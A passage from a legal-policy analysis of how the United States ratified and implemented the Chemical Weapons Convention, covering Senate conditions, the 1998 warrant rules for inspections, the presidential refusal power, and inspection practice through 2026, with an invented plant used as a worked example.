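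James Inhofe of Oklahoma replied that the association represented only 192 large companies. He said, without citing a survey, that thousands of smaller ones opposed the treaty because it would shut them out of the competition. The main trade group for smaller producers, whose 260 members typically had fewer than 50 employees, also supported ratification. The industry's support made companies less likely to refuse inspections, but no trade association could waive its members' Fourth Amendment rights, let alone those of other companies, so the need for warrants remained.

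Biden and Lugar argued mainly that the United States would benefit from joining. Lugar said that intrusive inspections and trade records would improve American intelligence about other countries' weapons. Biden thought staying out would worsen every problem the critics had raised. He also pointed out that the critics contradicted themselves by wanting hostile states to join before the United States did while arguing that those states' membership would make the treaty worthless.

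Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, answered the constitutional objection in the Congressional Record (1997) for April 24, saying that the Senate had "fully protected the constitutional rights of our businesses" by requiring inspection teams to get a warrant before entering any American facility. He overstated the requirement, because no warrant was needed if the owner consented, and American officials would seek the warrant rather than the inspectors. But he correctly identified the main change since 1996, when the bill to carry out the treaty had let officials decide whether to seek a warrant.

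### The votes of April 23 and 24

Helms, Kyl, Biden and the administration had negotiated for about a month over 33 conditions and agreed on 28. The leaders then arranged an unusual procedure, described in the Congressional Record (1997) for April 23. The Senate began with Helms's draft, Senate Executive Resolution 75, which contained all 33 conditions. It rejected the draft by voice vote and, as agreed in advance, immediately reconsidered it. Senators then approved the 28 agreed conditions together, without a roll call. The other five would stay in the resolution unless a majority voted to strike them.

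This arrangement let opponents go on record for the treaty in its strictest form, and Kyl and eight other Republicans had their votes in favor noted. It also kept Helms's five conditions in place unless supporters won a separate vote against each. Supporters benefited too, because they needed only a simple majority to remove a condition and avoided a final vote on a resolution that would have kept the United States out of the treaty.

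| Condition | What it required | Supporters' main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Russia must first ratify the treaty, make progress under earlier agreements on chemical weapons, and commit itself to giving them up | Russian hard-liners could keep the United States out |
| 30 | Countries with chemical weapons programs or that sponsor terrorism, including North Korea, Iraq and China, must first ratify | The most hostile governments would decide when the United States could join |
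| 31 | The President must bar inspectors from certain countries, including Iran and Cuba | Other countries would bar American inspectors in return |
| 32 | Members must first delete Article X, on help against chemical attack, and amend Article XI, on chemical trade | Any single member could veto the change |
| 33 | The President must certify high confidence in detecting one metric ton of illegal agent within a year | No intelligence agency could meet the standard |

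The Senate held a closed session on classified information on the morning of April 24. It then took up Condition 30 first and struck it by 71 votes to 29. All 45 Democrats voted to remove it, as did 26 Republicans, including John Warner, Spencer Abraham and Pat Roberts, three of the Republicans who had publicly declared their support the day before. The Senate struck the other four conditions in separate votes.

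Condition 31 was the only one of the five that dealt with inspections in the United States. Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, suspected that inspectors from a country such as Iran would come to collect secrets. Wellstone answered that the treaty already let the United States reject individual inspectors from the list the organization proposed each year. A ban by nationality would exclude a harmless Chinese inspector but admit a known spy from a country the ban did not cover. It could also lead other governments to reject American inspectors, whom the United States wanted on teams looking for violations abroad.

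Wellstone had the better argument, since the President did not need a fixed rule to protect American plants from inspectors he distrusted. Still, Condition 31 was the hardest of the five to dismiss, because it would not have prevented ratification. Lott thought it was the most likely to survive. That evening the Senate consented to the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

### The conditions on inspections

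The U.S. Senate (1997) made its 28 conditions "binding upon the President." Most concerned money, intelligence, Russia or military defenses. Four directly affected inspections of private plants.

Condition 12 provides that nothing in the Convention requires or authorizes any action that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". Domestically, this added little to *Reid v. Covert*, under which a treaty already could not override constitutional rights. The quoted phrase was aimed more at other governments, and made clear that the United States would not let them or the treaty organization decide what its Constitution allowed.

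Condition 16 covers inspectors and other staff who leak trade secrets. If the President finds persuasive evidence that an employee of the organization deliberately disclosed an American company's confidential information and caused it a financial loss, he must tell Congress within 30 days. The head of the Technical Secretariat then has 270 days to waive the employee's immunity from legal action. If he does not, the United States must withhold half of its yearly contribution until he does or the company is satisfied. Another condition capped the regular contribution at $25 million, so the penalty could reach about $12.5 million a year. This gave the organization a strong reason to cooperate. However, Condition 16 did not compensate the company or cover careless leaks. The 1998 law added a way for owners to claim compensation.

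Condition 18 required the President to certify that no sample taken in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. A chemical sample can reveal how a company makes its product, and the company has no control over what a foreign laboratory does with it. The condition kept samples within reach of American courts and officials, but it could not protect information that inspectors learned by observation.

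Condition 28 addressed the Fourth Amendment objection. Before ratifying, the President had to certify that American officials would get a warrant whenever an owner withheld consent. They would need an administrative warrant from a federal magistrate judge for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. The draft of April 23 had required the administrative warrant for routine inspections conducted "on an involuntary basis". The final text changed this to "where consent has been withheld", which is clearer about when officials must go to court.

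The administration gave up two arguments by accepting this condition. It could no longer use the exception for closely regulated industries to inspect a chemical plant without a warrant, even if a court would have allowed it. It also could not rely on Holum's suggestion that an administrative warrant would be enough for a challenge inspection. The first concession mattered little, since judges should rarely refuse a warrant for a routine visit. The second was more serious, because probable cause could be hard to show from another government's accusation.

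### Conditions in place of reservations

A country that objects to part of a treaty can often join with a reservation, a formal statement that excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that country. Article XXII of the Convention forbids reservations to its main articles and allows reservations to the annexes only if they are compatible with the treaty's purpose. Negotiators include such bans so that members cannot exempt themselves from the parts they dislike.

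The Senate objected to the ban on reservations in Article XXII. Condition 1 required the President to inform every other member that the Senate reserved the right to attach reservations despite the ban. In Condition 17, the Senate added its view that American negotiators should never again agree to such a clause. But the Senate did not use reservations to change the articles on inspection, and instead gave instructions to the President.

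Many of these instructions required certifications from the President before he could ratify the Convention by depositing a formal document with the United Nations. Through them, the Senate changed how the United States and its partners would carry out the treaty but left its text unchanged. Condition 7, for example, required assurances that the Convention would not weaken the export controls of the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that restrict trade in chemicals useful for weapons. By April 24 the administration had obtained confirmations from all 30 governments in the group.

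For an American plant owner, a Senate condition can be as useful as a reservation. Condition 28 requires officials to get a warrant, whatever the United States promised other governments in the treaty. Unlike a valid reservation, however, this instruction to the President does not reduce the country's obligations to the other members. The treaty's clause on constitutional obligations does not cover most routine inspections, so the United States could obey Condition 28 and still break its promise to admit inspectors.

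The limit on samples in Condition 18 comes closest to a true reservation. It restricts where the organization may test material from American plants. The Senate had more legal freedom to set this limit because the rules on samples and laboratories are in an annex, where Article XXII allows some reservations. But other countries could demand the same privilege, and a government suspected of cheating could then insist that its samples be tested on its own territory.

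### What won the votes

Condition 28, the warrant requirement, helped win support for the treaty. Hagel said he would have voted against the treaty in its original form, and when he explained his support, he mentioned the warrant requirement first of the 28 conditions. Lott also put it first in his list of improvements, saying that senators had been worried about a constitutional problem and that "now it has been addressed".

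Yet warrants do not seem to have been the main concern of most undecided Republicans. Condition 28, the warrant rule, was not among the six conditions Grams named as most important. Hutchison cared about the Fourth Amendment but still refused to support the treaty without the contested conditions. Kyl and Helms had secured the warrant rule in the negotiations but still opposed the treaty. The chemical industry had endorsed the treaty months before the Senate adopted Condition 28.

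Lott called Articles X and XI "the most serious question". He feared that hostile countries would use them to obtain chemical technology and learn about American defenses. On the morning of the vote, Clinton sent him a letter promising to "be prepared to withdraw" if other members used the articles in ways that endangered American security. Lott told the Senate that Clinton had promised to withdraw, which overstated the letter. Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, thought either side could use the letter to argue its case. Lott still treated it as an important concession and announced his support that afternoon.

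To address other groups of senators, the administration also accepted that American troops could use tear gas to rescue downed pilots, limited U.S. payments to the treaty organization, and agreed to the State Department changes Helms wanted. Dole endorsed the treaty on April 23. Biden understood that Dole had a chance meeting with Edward Rowny, a retired general and arms negotiator, in a coffee shop at the Watergate Hotel, and then decided that the new conditions corrected the treaty's defects.

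If every Democrat voted for the treaty, as Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont expected, supporters needed 22 Republicans, and they got 29. The warrant rule may have persuaded several of them, but its separate effect cannot be measured because senators approved it together with 27 other conditions. Lott gave broader reasons for voting yes, citing the commitments of two presidents, the advice of military commanders, and his judgment that the country would be "marginally better off" inside the treaty.

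## The 1998 law on warrants and presidential refusal

The Senate's consent committed the United States to admit foreign inspectors, but no statute yet let officials take them into a private plant against the owner's will. On May 13, 1997, nineteen days after the ratification vote, the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on S. 610, the administration's bill to carry out the Convention. Senators and officials then rewrote the bill, and the Senate passed it by voice vote on May 23. The new text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997), already contained the warrant rules and the presidential power of refusal that are in the law today. President Clinton did not sign it until October 21, 1998.

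### Seventeen months in Congress

Little of the delay came from disagreement over chemical inspections. The House had its own bill, H.R. 1590. According to Yoo, it set up a warrant process for challenge inspections but not for routine ones. In November 1997 the House adopted the Senate's text instead, but attached it to the Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act, a bill to punish foreign companies that helped Iran build missiles.

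Benjamin Gilman, the New York Republican who sponsored the sanctions, explained in the Congressional Record (1997) why they were joined to the chemical bill. The administration opposed the sanctions, which were aimed mainly at Russian firms, but wanted the chemical bill, so Gilman hoped that Congress could get both enacted by combining them. He added that the chemical bill had support across the political spectrum, even from Kyl and Helms.

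On May 21, 1998, the Office of Management and Budget warned in *H.R. 2709* (1998) that the President's senior advisers would recommend a veto, and asked Congress to pass the chemical bill separately. The Senate approved the combined bill the next day by 90 votes to 4 (Leklem, *CWC Implementing Legislation Passed by Senate; Future Uncertain*, 1998). The House accepted the Senate's version on June 9 by 392 to 22 (Voteview, *105th Congress > House > Vote 839*, 1998).

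Clinton vetoed the bill on June 23. In *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation* (Clinton, 1998), he objected that the sanctions required too little evidence and punished small violations as harshly as large ones. A company that transferred a few grams of aluminum powder could face the same penalty as one that made a major contribution to a missile program. He also thought the sanctions would damage cooperation with Russia, which had begun to tighten its own export controls.

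His complaints about the chemical part were much narrower. He said he was disappointed that Congress had attached that part to the sanctions, and that three provisions on liability and sanctions could interfere with his constitutional powers. One of them directed the United States to oppose international loans to people and companies involved in the theft of American trade secrets. He did not object to the section that let him refuse an inspection.

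Both houses had passed the bill by far more than the two thirds needed to override a veto, but Congress did not override Clinton's. Meanwhile, the government could not declare the activities of commercial chemical plants to the treaty organization. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Vetoes Bill With CWC Provision* (1998) described this as "technical noncompliance" with the Convention. In *Still Rudderless*, the arms control analyst Amy Smithson called such language a euphemism for breaking a binding treaty obligation.

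Congress finally put the chemical bill into an omnibus spending bill for fiscal year 1999. The House passed it on October 20 by 333 to 95, the Senate passed it the next day by 65 to 29, and Clinton signed it immediately. Two days later, in *Statement on Signing the Omnibus Consolidated and Emergency Supplemental Appropriations Act, 1999*, Clinton (1998) objected that several other provisions intruded on his powers, including limits on peacekeeping and on relations with Vietnam. He welcomed the chemical law and again raised no objection to the refusal power.

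Smithson blamed the long delay on neglect and "political gamesmanship" between Congress and the President. Few members of either house voted against the chemical bill, which supports her explanation. According to Leklem, members of both parties objected to the presidential refusal power and to a ban on sending samples abroad, but momentum behind the Iran sanctions, which were linked to the bill, prevented any change. Both provisions remained in the final Act.

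### Notice and consent

The Act makes the State Department the "National Authority", which deals with the treaty organization and must authorize every inspection in the United States. In June 1999 Clinton assigned the Commerce Department to obtain and carry out certain warrants. The following month, the department proposed rules in the Federal Register under which its staff would also lead the American officials who accompany the inspectors.

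Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, an FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, except at plants that destroy American chemical weapons, where a later amendment made the agent optional. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration may not join the team. Their exclusion probably reassured owners who feared that a treaty inspection would turn into a search for pollution or safety violations, though the FBI agent's presence may have worried owners who feared a criminal investigation.

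For a routine inspection, the State Department must send the owner written notice within six hours of hearing from the Technical Secretariat, or as soon as possible after that. The notice gives the date, the inspectors' names and titles, and the information the Secretariat supplied about why it selected the site. For a challenge inspection, the department may choose when to notify the owner, but must pass on the appropriate evidence or reasons the accusing country provided. If officials cannot deliver either kind of notice, they may post it at the site.

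Officials must then ask for consent. Under the U.S. Code, the owner, operator, occupant or person in charge of the site may withhold it "for any reason or no reason". They do not have to identify a trade secret, a defect in the paperwork or a constitutional objection.

Some plants also have a facility agreement, which the United States negotiates with the treaty organization to settle what areas, records and equipment inspectors may examine. The Senate's bill required one for each Schedule 2 plant subject to inspection unless the owner and the Secretariat agreed to do without it. Owners of Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemical plants could request one. Owners could help prepare for the negotiations and could often observe them.

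### A routine inspection with a warrant

Suppose an invented company, Harlan Foam, makes 900 metric tons of phosgene a year at a plant in Ohio. Armies used phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, as a weapon in the First World War, and industry now uses it to make plastics. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the Technical Secretariat tells the State Department that it has selected the plant for a routine inspection. The department delivers its notice by 3 p.m., and Harlan's manager refuses consent without giving a reason.

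A Commerce Department lawyer asks a federal magistrate judge for an administrative warrant. The proceeding is *ex parte*, without the owner, unless the government asks for a different procedure. The lawyer must submit a sworn statement, or affidavit, that shows eight things:

| What the affidavit must show | At Harlan Foam |
|---|---|
| The Convention is in force for the United States | It has been since April 29, 1997 |
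| The site must file reports and is open to routine inspection | The plant makes more than 200 metric tons of phosgene a year |
| The inspection has a purpose the Act allows | Inspectors will check that the plant's activities match its reports |
| The items, documents and areas that officials want to search or seize | The phosgene unit, its control room, and records of production and shipments |
| The inspection stays within the yearly limits | Inspectors have not visited the plant this year, and this would be the country's 13th routine inspection |
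| The Secretariat selected the site under the treaty's procedures | Its software chose the plant at random, using the permitted weights |
| The earliest start and latest finish | 8 a.m. on Friday and 8 p.m. on Saturday |
| The length of the visit is within the treaty's limit, unless the owner agrees to more | The visit will last no more than 24 hours |

If the affidavit shows all this, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. The warrant repeats these details and names the inspectors, any observers and the accompanying American officials, if the government knows who they are. Harlan must then admit the team, but the inspectors cannot use this warrant to search a sales office or an unrelated laboratory.

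The word "shall" leaves the judge little room to refuse. The first version of S. 610 also directed judges to issue warrants promptly, but based on only four facts. The final list requires more. Officials must describe what they want to search, as the Fourth Amendment requires of every warrant, and show how the Secretariat chose the site, which provides the neutral plan that *Camara* calls for. They must also give the judge any appropriate information they have about whether the selection was reasonable.

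The rules on selection differ by type of chemical. The Secretariat must choose at random among plants like Harlan's and those that make ordinary organic chemicals. It may adjust the odds to spread inspections fairly around the world and to reflect what it knows about each site's chemicals, equipment and activities. For Schedule 2 plants, it considers the results of earlier inspections and the risk posed by the chemical and the site. At private Schedule 1 plants, the risk determines how often inspectors come, how long they stay and how closely they look.

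Although random selection is easy to defend in court, a judge would find it hard to verify. If the Secretariat reveals only that its software chose Harlan, the judge may have to rely on an American official's sworn statement that the program worked as the treaty requires. This procedure resembles Justice Clark's 1967 prediction of preprinted warrants with a blank for the address, although Congress set many conditions that officials must meet.

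### The limit of 20 inspections

The warrant section restates two limits on how often inspectors may visit. For plants that handle Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or ordinary organic chemicals, officials must show that the site "has not been subject to more than 1 routine inspection" in the current year. Read literally, this would permit a second visit, since a site with one earlier inspection has not had more than one. An owner could argue that Congress meant to allow only one visit a year.

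The second limit applies to Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemical plants. Officials must show that the new visit will not bring "the number of routine inspections in the United States" above 20 for the year. The Convention's cap counts only these two kinds of plant, but the statute's wording is broader, so an owner could argue that visits to Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants also count. If inspectors had already made 12 visits to those plants and 8 to the other two kinds, Harlan could claim that the country had reached its limit, even though the Convention would still allow 12 more visits. The wording makes this a reasonable argument, but a court that wanted to avoid a conflict with the treaty would probably reject it.

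Neither limit applies to challenge inspections. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* (1998) reported that the law strictly limited the number of American facilities open to challenge inspection, but the warrant section sets no such limit.

The definition of a routine inspection also has a gap. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate's bill excluded an "initial inspection", the first visit to a declared site, from that definition. An owner could therefore argue that the administrative warrant procedure does not cover first visits. The Commerce Department's 1999 proposal closed the gap by treating both first and later visits as routine. That is the sensible reading, because the Fourth Amendment would require a warrant for a first visit without the owner's consent, and Congress wrote no other warrant procedure for first visits.

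### A challenge inspection with a criminal warrant

Now suppose another member of the Convention accuses Harlan of filling artillery shells with phosgene and demands a challenge inspection. The manager refuses again. This time officials need a criminal warrant, based on probable cause. Congress did not tell judges to issue these warrants promptly, and whether Harlan was selected at random is irrelevant.

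Officials must give the judge the accusing country's evidence or reasons and any other evidence of "a violation of this chapter", meaning the Act. They must also explain how long the inspection would last, which areas and records the team would examine, and what samples it would take. The distinction between the Act and the Convention matters because a treaty binds governments, while a criminal warrant concerns an offense that someone in the United States may have committed. The Act makes it a crime to produce or possess chemical weapons, which would include filling the shells.

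If the accuser offers only a statement that an unnamed source saw "suspicious activity" at Harlan, the judge should refuse the warrant. The statement doesn't show how the source learned this, whether the source is reliable, or where in the plant the activity took place. Without a warrant, the inspection cannot go ahead unless Harlan consents, even if the Technical Secretariat's team has already landed in Washington.

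The case would be different if the accuser supplied dated photographs of empty shells in Harlan's north warehouse and the FBI found invoices showing that the company had bought them. A judge could then authorize inspectors to search the warehouse, the pipes connecting it to the phosgene unit, and the related computer files, and to take samples from the equipment. The warrant would have to list each of these. Inspectors could not use the evidence about the warehouse to justify searching the manager's home.

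Officials may not always need evidence of a finished weapon, because the Act also makes it an offense to willfully withhold a required report. If invoices showed that Harlan had hidden half its phosgene production, officials might establish probable cause without proving what the company did with the phosgene. The search would still have to be limited to evidence of the reporting offense, so inspectors might see less of the plant than the accusing country wanted.

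### When refusing entry becomes a crime

The Act gives owners a right to refuse consent, but section 6726 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to refuse entry "willfully". These rules don't conflict, because the offense covers only an inspection "authorized by this chapter", and if the owner refuses consent, officials have no authority to enter until a judge issues a warrant. Harlan's manager commits no offense by turning the team away before a warrant is issued, but may commit one by locking the gate after seeing the warrant.

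Congress clarified this point when it rewrote S. 610. Leahy told the Senate that the original bill could have been read as punishing an owner who withheld consent. At the May 13 hearing, a Justice Department witness conceded that the section was inelegant and did not account for the procedure the Senate had made a condition of ratification. The committee then added the express right to refuse. Leahy said the new language affirmed every American's right to make the government get a warrant.

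Under the Senate's bill, an owner who unlawfully kept inspectors out after that point faced a civil fine of up to $25,000, half the maximum in the first version. Each day counted as a separate violation. A knowing violation could also bring a criminal fine and up to a year in prison. An owner facing a civil fine could request a hearing before an administrative law judge and then take the case to a federal appeals court.

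This procedure already largely provided the review before punishment that the Supreme Court later required in *Patel*. Harlan does not take part in that review if the government applies for the warrant *ex parte*. But the manager can wait for a judge's decision without risking a fine, which Camara could not do in 1967.

### What inspectors may see and take

An inspection may extend to anything on the premises that bears on compliance with the Convention, including records, equipment and vehicles, unless a warrant or facility agreement sets narrower limits. The U.S. Code then lists information that inspectors normally may not examine:

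- financial, pricing, sales and marketing data, other than shipment data
- personnel data
- research and patent data
- records that a company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules
- people and vehicles entering the site, and people and personal passenger cars leaving it

These exclusions apply "unless required by the Convention", which limits the protection they give. Harlan could keep inspectors away from its price lists because prices reveal little about how much phosgene the plant made. Research data are harder to exclude if inspectors are trying to determine whether the company was developing a weapon. The owner and the inspectors could disagree about what the Convention requires, and the list alone would not resolve the disagreement. A warrant that names particular records would give Harlan firmer protection.

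Other rules protect information after the visit. The first version of S. 610 would have exempted everything the government learned under the treaty from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records. Leahy objected that this would hide even basic facts, such as the number of inspections. The Senate narrowed the exemption to confidential business information. An official who knowingly leaked such information could go to prison for up to five years, and the bill's confidentiality rules also covered the Technical Secretariat's employees.

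The owner decides whether the plant's own staff, the inspectors or someone else present will take a chemical sample. No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad. This ban turned the Senate's Condition 18, which had required a promise from the President, into domestic law.

Leklem thought the ban violated both the wording and the purpose of the Convention. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Smithson expected inspectors to need outside laboratories only rarely, because they bring their own testing equipment. But she thought detailed analysis at a laboratory certified by the treaty organization might be crucial in those few cases. Even technically sound work by an American laboratory might not convince a government that suspected the United States of cheating.

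Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, suggested reducing the problem with acoustic devices that scientists at Los Alamos had developed to identify a known chemical agent inside a closed container. Inspectors could then check a container without taking a sample that might reveal a company's process. The devices would help little with an unfamiliar chemical, because they need a known substance for comparison.

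### Constitutional waivers and federal liability

The ban on required waivers, now section 6712 of the U.S. Code (*No abridgement of constitutional rights*), prevents the government from requiring a company to waive its constitutional rights to get a contract. If Harlan sells foam to the Navy, the Navy cannot make the contract depend on advance consent to treaty inspections. The ban also covers "any benefit from the United States", such as a federal grant.

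Congress repeated the rule for contractors in procurement law, at 41 USC 436. The Senate's version included an exception that let an agency require a contractor to admit officials checking whether it had performed the contract. Under this exception, the Navy could inspect its foam but could not bring in the Technical Secretariat to look for chemical weapons. Neither section stops an owner from consenting when inspectors arrive.

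Biden voted for the bill but was troubled by these limits. They took away the government's simplest way to avoid warrants at plants that depended on federal business. The loss was modest for routine inspections, because an owner who refuses one can delay it only until a judge signs a warrant. It was greater for challenge inspections, where advance consent would have removed the need to show probable cause.

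The liability rules cover losses that a valid warrant cannot prevent. Section 6713, printed as section 103 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998), treats an inspector's action under the Convention as an action by the United States for a public purpose. The owner can seek compensation for takings and damages for other legal wrongs, and the government cannot claim sovereign immunity, the usual rule against suing it without its permission.

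If Harlan believes an inspector stole its manufacturing process, it can file a takings claim in the Court of Federal Claims, but it must notify the State Department at least a year beforehand. The department uses that year to seek redress from the treaty organization or the inspector's government. If the case goes ahead and Harlan presents enough initial evidence of a leak, the government must disprove the claim.

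The court considers factors including the value of the information, how easily others could have obtained it, and whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. Harlan could therefore rely partly on a foreign competitor's sudden success, even if nobody saw the inspector hand over the secret.

Several senators thought this was too generous. Leahy hoped claims would not become "a surer bet than the lottery", because the government would struggle to prove that a leak had not happened and might settle weak cases. Biden complained that a company could win without proving its case by the normal civil standard. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, wanted companies to take reasonable steps to recover their losses from the spy or the foreign competitor before turning to American taxpayers.

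Congress tried to shift the cost of inspectors' misconduct to those responsible. The Attorney General may sue a foreign government that directed an inspector's misconduct and refused to reimburse the United States. American companies may sue foreign competitors that use stolen information. Inspectors whose actions make the United States liable, and foreign companies that knowingly helped them, face sanctions for at least ten years. Governments that knowingly helped face sanctions for at least five years. These measures may deter theft, but the Treasury still bears the loss if the United States cannot collect.

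### What the President must determine

Warrants protect an owner from unreasonable searches. Section 6727 of the U.S. Code gives the President a separate power to protect the government's interests, regardless of the owner's wishes. "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", the President may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".

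This standard is low because the President does not have to find that harm is likely or serious, or that less drastic precautions would fail. The power covers both private and government facilities. Critics focused on challenge inspections, but the section refers to any request to inspect, so it also appears to cover routine visits.

The opening phrase is the only express limit on refusal besides the required determination. On a strict reading, the President could not refuse an inspection to hide chemical weapons, or refuse so many that the treaty stopped working. On a looser reading, the phrase only reminds the President of the treaty's purpose. The strict reading gives the words some effect and is more faithful to the treaty, but Congress did not name anyone to enforce it.

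Congress also did not require a written explanation, set a deadline or provide for an appeal. It did not clearly prohibit judicial review either. An earlier section bars courts from reviewing the President's objection to an individual inspector, but section 6727 contains no similar ban. A lawyer could therefore argue that Congress chose not to exclude the courts here.

That argument would help only if someone had a reason to sue and a legal claim that a court would hear. A plant's owner usually has nothing to gain from forcing an inspection. A company that wanted to clear its name might object, but judges are reluctant to second-guess a President's decisions about national security. American courts would leave the accusing government's complaint to diplomacy.

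Congress could investigate a refusal or change the law. The Act requires an annual report to congressional committees. The Senate's list of the report's contents included the number of inspectors the United States had barred and any inspections that had encountered problems abroad, but did not specifically include inspections the President had refused. A President could therefore comply with that list without telling Congress about a refusal in the United States.

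### The conflict with the treaty

Suppose Harlan rents part of its site to a contractor that makes a secret coating for military aircraft. The accusing country demands a challenge inspection, and both Harlan and the contractor consent, so no constitutional problem remains. But the President decides that the inspectors might learn how the coating works and refuses to let them in.

Section 6727 lets the President block an inspection because it threatens US military secrets, but the Convention gives the President no such veto. Under the Convention, only the Executive Council can block a challenge inspection, by a three-quarters vote (31 of its 41 members), and such a threat is not one of its permitted grounds.

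The treaty protects secrets through managed access, so American officials could cover the contractor's equipment and offer other evidence that any closed rooms held no chemical weapons. The treaty's clause on constitutional obligations would not justify a total refusal at Harlan, because it covers searches and property rights, not military secrecy. American officials could still follow section 6727, since a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty in domestic law, but the United States would then have broken its promise to the other members.

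Biden raised this objection on the day the Senate passed the bill. He said the United States had agreed to inspections less than a month earlier, subject to its constitutional requirements, and that refusing one would violate the treaty in nearly every case. He also thought the section would do harm even if no President used it, because China and other countries would cite it to justify their own refusals. Leklem reported that officials at the treaty organization were especially concerned about the section.

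The exception also departed sharply from the original American position. Smithson recounts that in 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections with no right of refusal. In her earlier article, she argued that the exception was unnecessary because the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had already accepted the treaty's inspection rules and its protections for secrets. None of the four Senate conditions on private inspections gave the President a general power of refusal.

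Supporters of the exception had a real concern that inspections would expose military and business secrets at home. Smithson acknowledged that some members of Congress believed this, but called their fears false. Orrin Hatch, the Utah Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said the bill as a whole advanced national security and protected constitutional rights. But his three reasons were compensation, warrants and the confidentiality of business information, none of which required letting the president refuse an inspection.

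A better defense of section 6727 is that the treaty's precautions may sometimes fail. Covering a machine does not help if its size, its location or the existence of the building is secret. A President might then refuse the inspection even without a statute, and section 6727 at least makes one elected official responsible for the decision. The exception is also discretionary, so a President can offer the inspectors partial access first.

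This defense supports a power for rare emergencies, but Congress wrote a broader one. It could have required the President to find that covering equipment or restricting access would not be enough, to report each refusal to Congress, and to offer the accusing country some other evidence. These requirements would have helped Congress and other governments tell whether the United States was protecting an aircraft coating or hiding a chemical weapon, although a total refusal would still have violated the treaty.

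## Inspections in practice and later treaties, 1999 to 2026

International inspectors first visited an American commercial chemical plant in May 2000, three years after the Convention took effect. Congress had passed the Implementation Act in October 1998, but federal agencies then argued over which of them would lead its implementation, and the Commerce Department did not issue its rules until December 30, 1999. Jonathan Tucker (2001), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?*, wrote that the European Union bore most of the burden of industry inspections in the meantime. In 1999 European governments refused to accept any more inspections until the United States complied.

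### How many inspections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had hosted 67 inspections of American industry by February 2006, according to the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*. In late 2008 BIS held a ceremony to mark the 100th inspection and put the pace at about one a month since the first (Bureau of Industry and Security 2008). The BIS *FY 2022 Annual Report* counts 10 inspections in a year when the pandemic still limited travel. The Commerce Department's 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* gives a figure of 21 for an unnamed year. Neither of the two later documents gives a running total, but these rates suggest a few hundred inspections by 2026. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, reports that the OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections worldwide in 2024, so the United States accounts for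 perhaps a tenth of the total.

The number of plants was far smaller than the Senate had heard. The 1993 estimate was at least 10,000 plants making ordinary organic chemicals. The 2025 filing counts 492 yearly declarations from such plants, along with 86 declarations and reports for Schedule 3 chemicals and 64 for Schedule 2. No American company currently declares a Schedule 1 production plant. If inspectors used all 20 visits the Convention allows each year at Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemical plants, each plant would have roughly a 1 in 29 chance of a visit, compared with 1 in 550 on the old figures. That weakens Yoo's argument that owners could not expect inspection, though these plants would still be inspected much less often than mines, whose owners can count on several visits every year.

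Costs have also been lower than opponents predicted. Companies reported spending an average of $11,928 per inspection, and the government spent $24,731. The filing estimates the cost of all industry labor on reports and inspections at about $894,000 a year, within the range of $250,000 to $2 million that Senator Boxer gave in 1997. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes 577 hours of work per inspection, which is based partly on mock inspections held before the program began. Some of the procedures Congress designed have hardly been needed. By 2025, companies had requested only two facility agreements, and the government had approved both.

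At 21 inspections a year, the ambiguity in the Act's limit of 20 routine inspections matters in practice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility agreements* (2024) applies the limit only to Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemical plants, so inspectors could lawfully make a 21st visit if at least one of the 21 was to a Schedule 2 plant. But an owner who refused that visit could have argued that the Act's broader wording barred any judge from issuing a warrant. The same regulation allows up to two visits a year at an ordinary organic chemical plant, which fits the literal reading of the Act's other limit.

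### Refusals and warrants

There is no publicly known case of an American owner persistently refusing an inspection under the Convention, officials asking a judge for a warrant, or a President using the national security exception. The Office of Technology Assessment had expected a handful of owners to refuse entry and cause embarrassing lawsuits, but that has apparently not happened in a quarter of a century.

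The absence of reports does not prove that every owner agreed at once. An owner who refused at first and consented later that day might leave no public record, and the government normally applies for warrants without the owner present. Under the U.S. Code, the President's yearly report to Congress on inspections has a classified part. A presidential refusal of a routine visit could remain confidential between Washington and The Hague. The refusal of a challenge inspection would be harder to hide, because the accusing country would have strong reason to complain.

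Owners have had good reasons to consent. An inspection costs them fairly little, and if they refused, the Act would normally require a judge to issue a warrant promptly. BIS also helps companies prepare, and had made 84 visits to plants for this purpose by late 2008. These facts suggest that a warrant requirement need not slow down routine inspections in an industry that supports the treaty. They are weak evidence of what would happen in an industry that opposes inspection, or whose secrets are worth much more than a day's production.

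The years of cooperation have also not resolved the legal questions from 1998. No known decision addresses whether a judge can rely on an official's sworn statement that the Secretariat's software chose a plant properly. No court has considered whether the phrase "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons" limits the President's power to refuse inspections.

### Disputes with federal officials

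Most of the reported conflict was between the inspectors and the American officials who accompanied them. Tucker wrote that inspected companies were generally willing to compromise, while Commerce Department officials "have dug in their heels". The officials drew plant site boundaries narrowly and would not let inspectors into undeclared plants on the same site unless the inspectors first identified a specific ambiguity about compliance. As a result, inspectors could not confirm that banned chemicals were absent. The treaty organization responded by inspecting the same companies repeatedly, so the burden of the dispute fell on their owners.

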